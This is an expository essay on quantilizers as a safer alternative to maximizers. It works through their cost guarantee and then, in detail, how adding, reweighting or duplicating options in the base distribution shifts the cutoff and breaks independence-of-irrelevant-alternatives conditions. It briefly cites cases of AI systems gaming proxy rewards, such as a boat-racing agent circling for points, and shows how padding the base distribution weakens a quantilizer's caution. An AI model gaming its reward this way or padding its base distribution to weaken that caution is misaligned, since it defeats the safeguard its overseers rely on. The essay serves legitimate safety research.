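# How a Quantilizer's Choices Depend on Its Base Distribution, and the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives

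## Quantilizers and three meanings of independence from irrelevant alternatives

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing among options when the available measure of their worth may be wrong. It ranks the options by that measure, keeps the top few per cent, and picks one of these at random. The percentage is a share of the probability in a distribution over the options, often a model of what a trusted person would do. This distribution determines both how far down the ranking the pick can fall and the relative odds of the options kept.

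Someone can therefore alter a quantilizer's choice without changing any option it was likely to choose. Adding bad options to the base distribution, or making the existing bad ones more common, can change which options fall in the top few per cent. Choice theorists have long argued that options nobody would pick should make no difference, an idea they call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The phrase covers several conditions of quite different strength, and a rule can violate one while satisfying another.

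### Why choose at random

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. The main paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, was presented at a workshop in 2016. Taylor wanted an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, the standard model of an idealized agent, which takes whichever option has the highest average score by its utility function. Such an agent can cause harm when its utility function leaves something out. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. It would crash the market if that made the most money.

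Less dramatic versions of this are common. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved large legs and fell over.

These cases result from how a maximizer selects, not from bad luck. We can treat an option's proxy utility, its stated score, as its real worth plus an error. An option can rank first because it is very good or because the error inflates its score, and a maximizer takes it either way. The severity of the problem depends on whether extreme worth or extreme error is more common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies this by keeping only the top fraction of candidates by proxy score and shrinking that fraction. (Goodhart's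 law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it.) If real worth has the heavier tail, meaning that very large values of worth occur more often than very large errors, selecting harder continues to help. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, the correlation between proxy score and real worth among the remaining candidates falls to zero and then turns negative, at which point selecting harder makes the expected result worse.

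A designer will rarely know which of these situations applies. Taylor's remedy is to limit the selection by reference to something one already has reason to trust. MIRI suggests a distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it, so strange plans get very little weight. An AI with the goal of reducing cancer rates might score well by giving people some other fatal illness first, but a quantilizer is unlikely to pick that plan because hardly any human would carry it out. An old objection to satisficers, agents that accept any option above some fixed score, is that they might well build a maximizer, because doing so is an excellent way to reach that score. By the same reasoning, a quantilizer will seldom build one if people seldom do.

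### The rule

D is the base distribution, U is the proxy utility, and q is a fraction above 0 and at most 1. A q-quantilizer lays the options end to end along a line of length 1, from highest to lowest proxy utility, giving each a length equal to its base probability. It then picks a point uniformly at random between 0 and q and chooses the option in which the point falls. The cutoff is the proxy utility at which the stretch from 0 to q ends.

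For a formula, let T(x) be the total base probability of the options that rank above x. Then the probability Q(x) of choosing x is

- D(x)/q if x lies wholly inside the top fraction, so that T(x) + D(x) ≤ q;
- (q − T(x))/q if x straddles the end of it, so that T(x) < q < T(x) + D(x);
- 0 if T(x) ≥ q.

The straddling option matters when q, the base probabilities or the set of options changes. Suppose five options a, b, c, d and e have proxy utilities 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a base probability of 0.2 each. With q = 0.4, the top fraction contains exactly a and b, so no option straddles the cutoff and the quantilizer chooses a and b with probability 0.5 each. With q = 0.5, the top fraction also includes half of c's base probability, so c straddles the cutoff.

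| Option | Proxy utility | Base probability | Chosen at q = 0.4 | Chosen at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| b | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| d | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.4, one can set the cutoff at 4, the utility of the last option inside the top 0.4 of the base distribution. Carey's formal definition sets it at 3 and then gives c a share of zero, so the choice probabilities are the same.

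A quantilizer needs a convention for handling options with equal utility. Taylor's definition allows any order among them, as Carey notes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers quantilizers among many other decision rules, instead divides the leftover probability among the tied options in proportion to their base probability. Taylor's two main results hold under either convention.

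At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution D. As q shrinks, it becomes a maximizer among the options to which D gives positive probability. In the example, it always chooses a when q is 0.2 or below.

### What the cap guarantees

The quantilizer chooses option x with probability at most D(x)/q, which is the option's cap. Options wholly inside the top fraction get exactly their cap, the option straddling the boundary gets less, and the rest get zero. In the example at q = 0.4, every cap is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

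Now suppose that each option x carries a hidden cost c(x), some harm that the proxy utility leaves out. (The function c has nothing to do with the option c.) Nobody knows these costs, and the only assumption about them is that none is negative. Taylor's first result is that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of sampling from D. The proof takes one line:

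Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ Σ (D(x)/q) c(x) = (1/q) Σ D(x) c(x).

The inequality holds term by term, because Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q and c(x) ≥ 0.

Suppose a has a hidden cost of 10 and the other options have none. Sampling from D then has an average cost of 2. The 0.4-quantilizer picks a half the time, so its average cost is 5. This is exactly 2/0.4, so no tighter bound holds in general. A maximizer's cost is 10, only twice the quantilizer's, because a is a common option under D. If a had a base probability of one in a million, the maximizer's cost would be a million times the average cost of sampling from D, while the quantilizer's would still be at most 2.5 times that average. This limit is higher for smaller fractions. MIRI gives 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

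Keeping to the cap is easy, of course. Copying D does it. Taylor's second result is that among all the rules that keep to the same cap, none earns more expected proxy utility than the quantilizer. Let P be any such rule, so P(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every x, and let m be the cutoff. Above the cutoff the quantilizer gives every option its full cap, so Q(x) − P(x) is zero or positive. Below the cutoff it gives nothing, so Q(x) − P(x) is zero or negative. Either way

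(Q(x) − P(x)) (U(x) − m) ≥ 0,

and for an option exactly at the cutoff the product is zero. Add this up over all the options. The terms in m cancel, because Q and P both sum to 1, and what remains is that expected proxy utility under Q is at least as high as under P. In the example the quantilizer earns 4.5 and the base distribution 3. A maximizer earns 5, but only by putting probability 1 on an option whose cap is 0.5.

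The cap and the cost guarantee amount to the same requirement. Suppose a rule P exceeds the cap on some option y. If y has a hidden cost of 1/D(y) and every other option has none, sampling from D costs exactly 1 on average, while P costs P(y)/D(y), which is more than 1/q. So a rule that keeps the cost guarantee for every possible cost function must keep to the cap, and of all such rules the quantilizer does best by the proxy. This excludes some compromises that look sensible, such as Carey's example of a rule that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to human behaviour. Such a rule still settles on one option, and where options form a near-continuum, any single one has almost no base probability, so the possible loss has no limit.

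The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. If they can be negative, the proxy can miss benefits as well as harms, and a quantilizer might exclude just those options whose unrecorded benefits offset the harms in D. Carey analyzes this using an unknown "implicit reward", positive or negative, that adds to the proxy. If implicit reward averages at least −k under D and never exceeds B for any option, then the quantilizer's average implicit reward is at least −k/q − B(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.4 and k = 2, allowing benefits of up to 1 lowers this bound from −5 to −6.5. If implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only copying D gives any guarantee. If harms have a limit but benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either copying D or outright maximizing, not from anything in between.

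Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley, and the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey used recordings of people playing (901, 3,835 and 380 respectively) as the base distribution. In all three tasks, the system that maximized the proxy exploited its flaws and did badly by the real measure, and the quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation of the recordings on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three to which the theoretical guarantee applies. Carey notes that the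 experiments depart from the theory because the trained systems only approximate a quantilizer and see only samples from the base distribution.

### Three conditions under one name

The discussion above takes D as given. The independence conditions compare choices across menus, where a menu is the set of options available on some occasion.

Contraction consistency goes back to Herman Chernoff in 1954. Amartya Sen later labelled it property α, and he and others have criticized it. It requires that anyone who would choose x from a menu would also choose x from any smaller menu that still contains x. Let C(S) be the set of options that the chooser might take from menu S. If S lies inside T, and x belongs to both S and C(T), then x must belong to C(S). A maximizer satisfies this condition. For example, if it takes a from {a, b, c}, it also takes a from {a, b}. In an old joke, the philosopher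 Sidney Morgenbesser violates the condition by ordering apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry, then switching to blueberry when he hears that the kitchen also has cherry.

For a chooser who picks at random, C(S) can stand for the options with some positive probability. But then the condition misses a good deal, since it doesn't register whether a probability is one in a thousand or nine in ten. Regularity fills the gap. Henry Block and Jacob Marschak formulated it in 1960, and with p(x, S) for the probability of choosing x from menu S it reads

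p(x, S) ≥ p(x, T) whenever x is in S and S lies inside T.

Under this condition, adding options can lower the probability of choosing an option x but can't raise it. Someone who picks uniformly at random satisfies the condition, because they choose a with probability 1/2 from {a, b} and 1/3 from {a, b, c}. Someone who chooses a with probability 0.5 from {a, b} and 0.6 from {a, b, c} violates it.

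Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *‘Regular’ Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*, call regularity arguably the weakest rationality condition in the literature on random choice. They also point out that it coincides with Chernoff's condition when there is no randomness. If every probability is 0 or 1, all that regularity forbids is a jump from 0 to 1 as the menu grows, and contraction consistency forbids precisely that jump. With real randomness the two separate. Regularity still implies contraction consistency, because an option with positive probability in the large menu must have at least as much in the small one. The reverse fails. The person who goes from 0.5 to 0.6 could give every option in every menu some chance, satisfying contraction consistency trivially, and would still break regularity. (The vocabulary isn't uniform: Dasgupta (2009), in *Contraction Consistent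 Stochastic Choice Correspondence*, uses "contraction consistency" for a broader condition that includes both.)

Luce independence, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, requires the ratio p(x, S)/p(y, S) to be the same in every menu S that contains both x and y. Suppose someone choosing between a and b picks a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. If c is added to the menu, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for a, b and c satisfy the condition, because a is still twice as likely as b, but probabilities of 1/3 each violate it. This is a strong condition, and the standard objection to it is the puzzle of the red bus and the blue bus.

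When all the probabilities are positive, Luce independence implies regularity. Let S lie inside T, and let p(S, T) be the probability that a choice from T lands somewhere in S. Since the odds within S are the same in both menus, going from T to S must multiply the probability of every option in S by one common factor. The new probabilities have to sum to 1, so the factor is 1/p(S, T). Hence

p(x, S) = p(x, T)/p(S, T) ≥ p(x, T),

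because p(S, T) is at most 1. That is regularity.

The converse is false, because regularity can hold while the odds between two options change. Suppose someone chooses each option in any pair with probability 0.5, but from {a, b, c} chooses a with probability 0.5 and b and c with probability 0.25 each. No option's probability rises when the menu grows, so regularity holds. But adding c to {a, b} changes the odds of a against b from 1:1 to 2:1, because all of c's probability comes from b.

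Quantilizers often give options zero probability, so a result that covers only positive probabilities isn't enough for them. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) covers the general case. It shows that Luce's axiom, p(x, T) = p(x, S) p(S, T), is equivalent to constant odds even when some probabilities are zero, provided that ratios of zero to zero are excluded. Its main theorem is that a rule satisfies the axiom exactly when it first keeps the options that are best according to some fixed preference, then picks among those with fixed weights. So a rule can give some options zero probability and still satisfy Luce's axiom, but only if the same preference determines which options are kept in every menu.

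A quantilizer works somewhat like this. When no option straddles the end of the top fraction, it makes a shortlist and then picks from it in proportion to base probability. But it is doubtful whether the shortlist comes from a fixed preference. Economists have studied rules with a shifting shortlist, mostly to explain why shoppers choose badly when they have too many products to choose from. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, prove that for a given way of shortlisting, regularity holds under every set of weights only if the shortlist is the one a utility maximizer would make.

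With a shortlist, adding an option can make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Suppose b has a weight of 1 and c a weight of 9, instead of their base probabilities in the running example. If both make the shortlist from {b, c}, b has a probability of 0.1. Now suppose that adding a, also with a weight of 1, raises the threshold for the shortlist and excludes c. The shortlist is then a and b, so b's probability rises to 0.5. The theorem alone doesn't show that a quantilizer has this problem, because Caliari and Petri hold the shortlist fixed while they vary the weights, and in a quantilizer the base probabilities determine both.

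The common name has confused people for decades. In 1973 Paramesh Ray compared the various conditions and put Luce's choice axiom "in a different category altogether", but in 1977 Luce called it a natural probabilistic version of Kenneth Arrow's principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues recount. Arrow's condition on voting rules and John Nash's on bargaining solutions also share the name but differ from each other. Arrow's holds the menu fixed and concerns what happens when voters change their rankings, while Nash's is in substance contraction consistency, applied to a rule that picks a single agreement from a set of possible ones.

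Which of the three does a quantilizer break, and does it matter?

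## How adding or reweighting options moves the cutoff

A quantilizer can break all three, and the five-option example contains a case. With q = 0.4, the quantilizer picks a or b with probability 0.5 each and never picks c, d or e. If c, d and e are removed, the base probabilities of a and b become 0.5 each, so a alone fills the top 0.4 and the quantilizer always picks a. Removing three options that it never picked lowers the probability of picking b from 0.5 to 0.

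Adding c, d and e to the menu of a and b raises b's probability from 0 to 0.5, which violates three conditions. Contraction consistency requires b to have some chance on the smaller menu because it has some chance on the larger one. Regularity doesn't allow added options to raise b's probability. Luce independence requires the ratio of a's probability to b's to be the same on both menus, but a and b are equally likely on the larger menu and b has no chance on the smaller one.

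Dasgupta and Pattanaik study a further condition, the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference, which limits how much an option's probability can rise when other options leave the menu. The option gains only because it faces less competition, so its probability should rise by no more than the combined probability of the options that left. This example violates the axiom because c, d and e had zero probability, yet removing them raised a's probability by 0.5. Dasgupta and Pattanaik prove that the axiom is equivalent to regularity for any rule that covers every possible menu.

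The quantilizer violates regularity. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a study of what shops should stock, notes that most standard models of choice satisfy it. Its examples include the multinomial logit, which is Luce's model in exponential form, and models in which each customer buys the available product they rank highest.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution for every menu, but its definition doesn't say how the distributions on different menus are related. These calculations assume that every option has a fixed weight, and that the base distribution D on a menu is the weights of the available options, rescaled to sum to 1. (*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* has an example of the simplest kind, a base distribution uniform over the available options.) This assumption is generous to the quantilizer because it makes D itself satisfy Luce independence,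 so any inconsistency in the quantilizer's choices must come from the cutoff.

### Adding options below the cutoff

Suppose a new option z, with the lowest proxy utility of all, joins the menu and takes a share ε of the new base distribution. Each old option's base probability shrinks from D(x) to (1 − ε)D(x). On the line from best to worst, z lies at the far end, so the top fraction q consists entirely of old options as long as they still have that much probability between them. But each old option now occupies only 1 − ε of its former length. A stretch of length q therefore covers what used to be a stretch of length q/(1 − ε), which gives an effective quantile of

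q′ = q/(1 − ε), provided that ε ≤ 1 − q.

Among the old options, the quantilizer now chooses exactly as a q′-quantilizer would have chosen before z arrived.

For example, someone might draw 100 options from D, keep the best 40 and pick one of those at random. Before z is added, those 40 are the top 40 per cent of the old options. If z is then added and makes up half of the draws, but ranks too low to be among the best 40, only 50 old options remain in the sample, and the best 40 are the top 80 per cent of them.

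Here ε = 0.5, so the effective quantile is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The quantilizer picks a, b, c and d with probability 0.25 each. The probabilities of c and d have both risen from 0, although the quantilizer never picks z.

| Share of z (ε) | Effective quantile | a | b | c | d | e | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
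| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.2, the probabilities match those of a 0.5-quantilizer in the original example. At ε = 0.6, the quantilizer no longer favors the better options among the old ones, and its probabilities match the old base distribution. Above 0.6, the old options no longer fill the top fraction, so z gets some probability. The middle rows don't require an unusual set of options. If all options have equal weight, adding five bad options to the original five gives ε = 0.5.

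Dilution breaks contraction consistency and regularity, since d has probability 0 on the small menu and 0.25 on the large one. It also breaks Luce independence, though the odds involve a zero. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, avoid division by stating the condition as a product. For a and c, it requires a's new probability times c's old one to equal c's new probability times a's old one. The first product is 0.25 × 0 = 0 and the second is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the condition fails.

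Dilution makes the quantilizer worse off by the proxy, whose expected value falls from 4.5 to 3.5. Caliari and Petri define choice overload similarly, as a violation of regularity that leaves the chooser worse off, and distinguish two explanations. One is limited attention, where shoppers fail to notice good products on a crowded shelf. The other is low discriminatory power, where shoppers notice every product but get worse at telling good from less good as the menu grows, so they accept more. Dilution resembles the second, since the quantilizer's cutoff drops from 4 to 2 even though it ranks all the options correctly by the proxy.

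Dilution also reduces the expected hidden cost. Suppose again that a has a hidden cost of 10 and every other option, including z, has none. Dilution with ε = 0.5 lowers the 0.4-quantilizer's expected cost from 5 to 2.5, because a's cap falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Adding low-utility options with no hidden cost thus makes a quantilizer more cautious and less useful. A designer who chose q = 0.4 as the right compromise between caution and usefulness now has the equivalent of a 0.8-quantilizer on the original base distribution, even though q hasn't changed. This is one example of the problem MIRI warned about in 2015, that the method "depends strongly" on how one specifies the action distribution.

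Changing the odds with which the quantilizer picks from its shortlist can't restore regularity. The shortlist from {a, b, c, d, e} is {a, b}, while the shortlist from {a, b} is just {a}. Any way of picking that gives b some chance in the first case violates regularity, because b has none in the second. The example also shows that quantilizing twice differs from quantilizing once. The shortlist therefore fails what choice theorists call path independence, which requires that splitting a menu into parts, shortlisting each part and then shortlisting the survivors give the same result as shortlisting the whole menu at once. Caliari and Petri show that at least one way of picking that gives every shortlisted option a chance satisfies regularity exactly when the shortlist is path-independent. The fixed-cap rule, a variant that sets its caps once and does not rescale them, is aimed at this problem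 with the shortlist.

### Adding options above the cutoff

Now let the new option y have the highest proxy utility, again with a share ε of the new base distribution. It lies at the near end of the line and fills the first ε of the top fraction, so the quantilizer picks it with probability ε/q, or with probability 1 if ε is at least q. A length of q − ε remains for the old options. Each of them has shrunk by the factor 1 − ε, so this remainder covers what used to be a stretch of

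q′ = (q − ε)/(1 − ε).

For any q below 1, this is smaller than q, so when the quantilizer doesn't pick y, it chooses among the old options as a stricter quantilizer would.

With q = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, the quantilizer picks y with probability 0.5, and the effective quantile for the old options is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A 0.25-quantilizer on the original five options would pick a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. Since the old options are now picked only half the time, these probabilities fall to 0.4 for a and 0.1 for b.

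No old option has gained probability, so contraction consistency and regularity both hold between these two menus. But the odds of a to b have gone from 1:1 to 4:1, which breaks Luce independence, even though a and b themselves are unchanged and their base probabilities are still equal. The odds changed because b was next to the cutoff and a was not. Each now has a base probability of 0.16, but y and a together take up 0.36 of the available 0.4, so only a quarter of b fits. If y's base probability rises to 0.25, b drops out altogether, and at 0.4 so does a.

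Both formulas are cases of a single one. Let r be the probability with which the quantilizer picks the newcomer. The newcomer then occupies a length of qr inside the top fraction, the old options occupy q(1 − r), and undoing the shrinkage gives

q′ = q(1 − r)/(1 − ε).

Setting r to 0 gives the formula for dilution, and setting it to ε/q gives the formula for insertion. If r is less than ε, meaning the quantilizer picks the new option less often than the base distribution does, the effective quantile rises and worse options become eligible. If r is greater than ε, the effective quantile falls and the weakest of the old choices lose the most probability. If r equals ε, the effective quantile stays at q.

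A single new option can produce equality. In the next table, the new option has a share of 0.2 and its place in the ranking varies, while q stays at 0.4. Options d and e have no chance of being chosen in any row.

| Rank of the new option | New option | a | b | c | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | Luce independence |
| Between a and b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | Luce independence |
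| Between b and c | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | None |
| Anywhere below c | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | All three |

A new option that ranks between b and c sits exactly at the old cutoff. Adding it shrinks the shares of a and b, and a fifth of the choice probability moves from them to the new option. If the new option ranks just below c instead, that fifth goes to c.

Several additions can also cancel each other out. If a new best option gets a share of 0.2 and a new worst option gets 0.3, the new options hold half of the base distribution. The quantilizer picks the new best option half the time, and a and b a quarter of the time each. So r = ε = 0.5, the effective quantile is still 0.4, and a and b keep their even odds. In general, additions don't move the cutoff if their total probability is the same under the quantilizer as under D. A batch of new options about as good as the existing ones will come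 close to meeting this condition, but a batch of mostly bad or mostly good options won't.

### What an addition can and cannot do

The three-case formula for a quantilizer's choice can be written as Q(x) = max(0, min(D(x), q − T(x))) / q. Here D(x) is the base probability of option x, and q − T(x) is how much of the top fraction q remains for x after all better options are included.

Adding a new option with a share ε between 0 and 1 always shrinks the length of each old option x to (1 − ε)D(x), but the change in the room depends on where the new option ranks.

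If the new option ranks above x, the total above x rises from T(x) to ε + (1 − ε)T(x), which equals T(x) + ε(1 − T(x)). The length and the room both shrink, so the smaller of the two can't grow. Adding an option above x therefore never raises x's probability, and lowers it if it was above zero.

If the newcomer ranks below x, the total above x shrinks to (1 − ε)T(x), which leaves more room for a lower-ranked option. The outcome depends on where x stood before.

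- If x lay wholly inside the top fraction, it still does, and its probability falls by the factor 1 − ε. It can't gain.
- If x lay outside, it had no probability, and it acquires some as soon as (1 − ε)T(x) is less than q, or equivalently when ε exceeds 1 − q/T(x). In the example at q = 0.4, any addition at the bottom lets in c. Option d needs one with a share of more than 1/3, and e one of more than 1/2.
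- If x straddled the cutoff, it gains when some other option ranks above it and ε is less than 1 − (q − T(x))/D(x). A larger addition shortens x by so much that the extra room is of no use to it.

So adding an option ranked below x can raise x's probability only if x was outside the top fraction or partly inside it. Regularity fails exactly when an option gains probability in one of these two ways. Contraction consistency fails in fewer cases, only when an option's probability rises from zero.

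In the original example with q = 0.5, regularity can fail while contraction consistency holds. The quantilizer chooses a and b with probability 0.4 each, and c, which straddles the cutoff, with probability 0.2. Adding a new worst option with a 0.1 share of the base distribution lowers the probabilities of a and b to 0.36 each and raises c's to 0.28, which violates regularity. Contraction consistency still holds because the options above d have 0.54 of the base distribution, more than q, so d remains excluded. Once the new option's share exceeds 1/6, contraction consistency fails too.

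If two options lie wholly inside the top fraction both before and after the addition, the odds between them don't change. Each has probability D(x)/q before the addition and (1 − ε)D(x)/q after it, so the ratio of their probabilities equals the ratio of their base probabilities on both menus. The odds between two options can change only if at least one of them is at the edge of the top fraction or has crossed it.

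Adding an option can also change nothing. This happens only when the newcomer ranks below the option with the highest proxy utility and that option still has a base probability of at least q after rescaling, so that it fills the whole top fraction and the quantilizer always picks it. Otherwise, if the quantilizer sometimes picks the newcomer, some old option must become less likely. If it never does, each option that was wholly inside the top fraction loses a share ε of its probability, and something lower down gains it. So a quantilizer that spreads its choice over many options, as it would in most of the uses people have in mind, breaks regularity whenever an option is added at the bottom and never picked, however small that option's base probability.

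### Changing the weights on a fixed menu

The same shifts can occur when the set of options stays the same and only their base probabilities change. This can be tested in the original example, at q = 0.4, by moving 0.1 of base probability from one option to another.

- From e to d, nothing happens. Both lie outside the top fraction before and after.
- From e to a, the quantilizer picks a with probability 0.75 and b with 0.25.
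- From a to e, it picks a with probability 0.25, b with 0.5 and c with 0.25.

When a becomes more common, it should gain on b, because a quantilizer is supposed to follow the base distribution within its top fraction. But a's base probability is now 1.5 times b's, while its chance of selection is three times b's. The remaining factor of 2 arises because the increase in a pushes half of b's probability below the cutoff. Moving base probability from a to e has a stranger effect. It raises c's chance of selection from zero to one in four, even though c's proxy utility and base probability stay the same.

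Contraction consistency doesn't apply here because it compares menus, and here there is only one. The same is true of regularity and of Luce independence as defined above. The condition that fails is a relative of Luce's that statisticians often use, and they too call it independence of irrelevant alternatives. The manual of the statistics program Stata defines it as the requirement that the relative probabilities of two alternatives not depend on the characteristics of other alternatives. Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* similarly says that the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities doesn't depend on whatever determines any third outcome.

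If an option's base probability counts as one of its characteristics, moving 0.1 from a to e breaks this requirement. Neither b nor c changed, so the odds between them should have stayed the same. But the quantilizer could pick b and not c before the move, and now it is twice as likely to pick b as c. The requirement can also fail when both options start with a nonzero chance of being picked. With q = 0.6, the quantilizer picks a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. Moving 0.1 from e to a changes these probabilities to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the odds of b to c go from 1:1 to 2:1.

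A narrower invariance does hold, because the quantilizer's choice depends on the base distribution only through the options in the top fraction. Moving probability among the options outside that fraction doesn't affect the choice, as long as their total probability stays the same. Moving probability from lower-ranked options to the option that straddles the cutoff doesn't affect it either, because all the added probability falls below the cutoff.

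The proviso about the total is easy to miss, because people don't usually get a base distribution as a list of fractions. Suppose D comes from a log of 1,000 recorded choices, 200 for each of the five options, and someone adds 1,000 more records of e. No one has deleted a record of a or b, but the log now has 2,000 entries, so the base probabilities of a, b, c and d have each fallen to 0.1, and e has 0.6. The 0.4-quantilizer now picks a, b, c and d with probability 0.25 each, just as it did when z arrived with half of the base distribution, and for the same arithmetical reason. Only the arrival of z breaks contraction consistency, because z is a new option and e was already on the menu. A check that looks only at how choices vary between menus would therefore miss the effect of the extra records of e, even if someone added them on purpose, though the share they add limits what they can achieve.

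### Between maximizing and imitating

At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from all of D, so there is no cutoff to move, and the formula for the effective quantile under insertion gives (1 − ε)/(1 − ε) = 1. If the base distribution on every menu comes from rescaling fixed weights, the odds between any two options are always the ratio of their weights, so the quantilizer satisfies Luce independence. Because the weights are positive, it also satisfies regularity and contraction consistency.

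At the other extreme, when q is small enough for the best option to fill the top fraction by itself, the quantilizer maximizes and so satisfies contraction consistency. Since every probability is then 0 or 1, it also satisfies regularity. Luce independence holds too, in its product form. Yang and Brandenburger arrange random choice rules in a hierarchy of four levels. The lowest level contains the rules that choose a single option with certainty from each menu, in a way that is consistent across menus, and all of these rules satisfy this form of independence.

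The two extremes fit the theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in which a fixed preference determines the shortlist and fixed weights determine the choice from it. For the maximizer, the preference is the proxy utility, and the weights matter only in a tie. For the imitator, every option ties, so only the weights matter. A quantilizer between these extremes doesn't fit the theorem, because the length of its shortlist depends on both the ranking and the weights.

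We can work out how the conditions fail between the extremes by considering every menu made from some or all of the five options, with equal weights.

| Fraction q | Contraction consistency | Regularity | Luce independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.75 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Above 0.75, below 0.95 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| From 0.95, below 1 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
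| 1 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The upper boundaries come from adding e to the menu {a, b, c, d}. On the four-option menu, 0.75 of the base distribution ranks above d, so d cannot be chosen when q is 0.75 or less. On the full menu only 0.6 ranks above it, so d can be chosen for any q above 0.6. (Smaller menus produce the same reversal for smaller values of q, down to 0.2.) When q is above 0.75, the cutoff can exclude only e, and only on the full menu. Contraction consistency then holds, because there is no larger menu on which e could become available again. Regularity can still fail. With q = 0.9, d has a probability of 0.15/0.9, about 0.17, on the four-option menu, and adding e raises it to 0.2/0.9, about 0.22. This gain disappears when q reaches 0.95. Luce independence fails for every q between 0.2 and 1 because the relative chances of a and b depend on the menu. At q = 0.95, for example,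 they are equally likely on the full menu, but a is more likely than b when only the two are available.

Larger menus widen the range of q over which contraction consistency and regularity fail. With n equally weighted options, where n is at least 4, contraction consistency fails when 1/n < q ≤ (n − 2)/(n − 1), and regularity fails when 1/n < q < 1 − 1/(n(n − 1)). With 100 options, contraction consistency fails for q from just above 0.01 to about 0.99, and regularity fails from just above 0.01 to about 0.9999. A 0.1-quantilizer violates both conditions whenever it has more than ten equally weighted options. Lowering q doesn't permanently prevent these failures, because for any fixed q above zero, adding enough bad options pushes the best option's base probability below q.

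A 1-quantilizer, which imitates D, satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives only if the relative weights of the existing options stay fixed when another option is added. If D models a person whose relative liking for a and b changes when c is available, the 1-quantilizer reproduces that change.

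## Where the base distribution comes from, and what duplicates do to it

The calculations so far gave every option a fixed weight and rescaled the weights to fit the menu. A designer has to get those weights from somewhere. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, raises this as a difficulty for quantilizers: "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" The answer matters here because it determines how D responds when the menu changes. There are four obvious candidates:

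- equal weight on every option in a list;
- a measure over descriptions, such as computer programs, that favors short ones;
- a model of what people do;
- a fixed measure over everything anyone might do, restricted to what is feasible at the moment.

The last restates the fixed-weight assumption. Equal weights and program measures also satisfy that assumption, provided everyone agrees on what counts as one option, but people mostly don't satisfy it.

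### Listing the same option twice

Suppose there are three options with proxy utilities 3, 2 and 1, each with a base probability of 1/3, and q = 1/3. The best option fills the top third, so the quantilizer always picks it. Now suppose the worst option is listed ten times, perhaps because a planning program worded the same plan in ten ways. The list then has twelve entries, each with a base probability of 1/12, and the top third consists of the best option, the middle one and two copies of the worst.

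| Copies of the worst option | Best | Middle | Worst (all copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The extra entries dilute the base distribution as any others would, even though they add no new options. With seven copies, the quantilizer does no better than a random pick from the original three options. With ten it does worse, with an average proxy score of 1.75 compared with 2 for a random pick. In general, with k copies, the quantilizer picks the best option with probability 3/(k + 2), which falls towards zero as k grows.

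Duplicating a decent option also distorts the choice. If the middle option appears ten times and the others once each, the quantilizer picks the middle option three-quarters of the time, though it never picked it without the duplicates.

The cost guarantee does not protect against duplicates, because it limits the quantilizer's expected cost only relative to that of the D it is given. Suppose the worst option has a hidden cost of 9 and the others have none. Listing that option ten times instead of once raises the average cost of sampling from D from 3 to 7.5, and the quantilizer's from 0 to 4.5. The guarantee holds in both cases.

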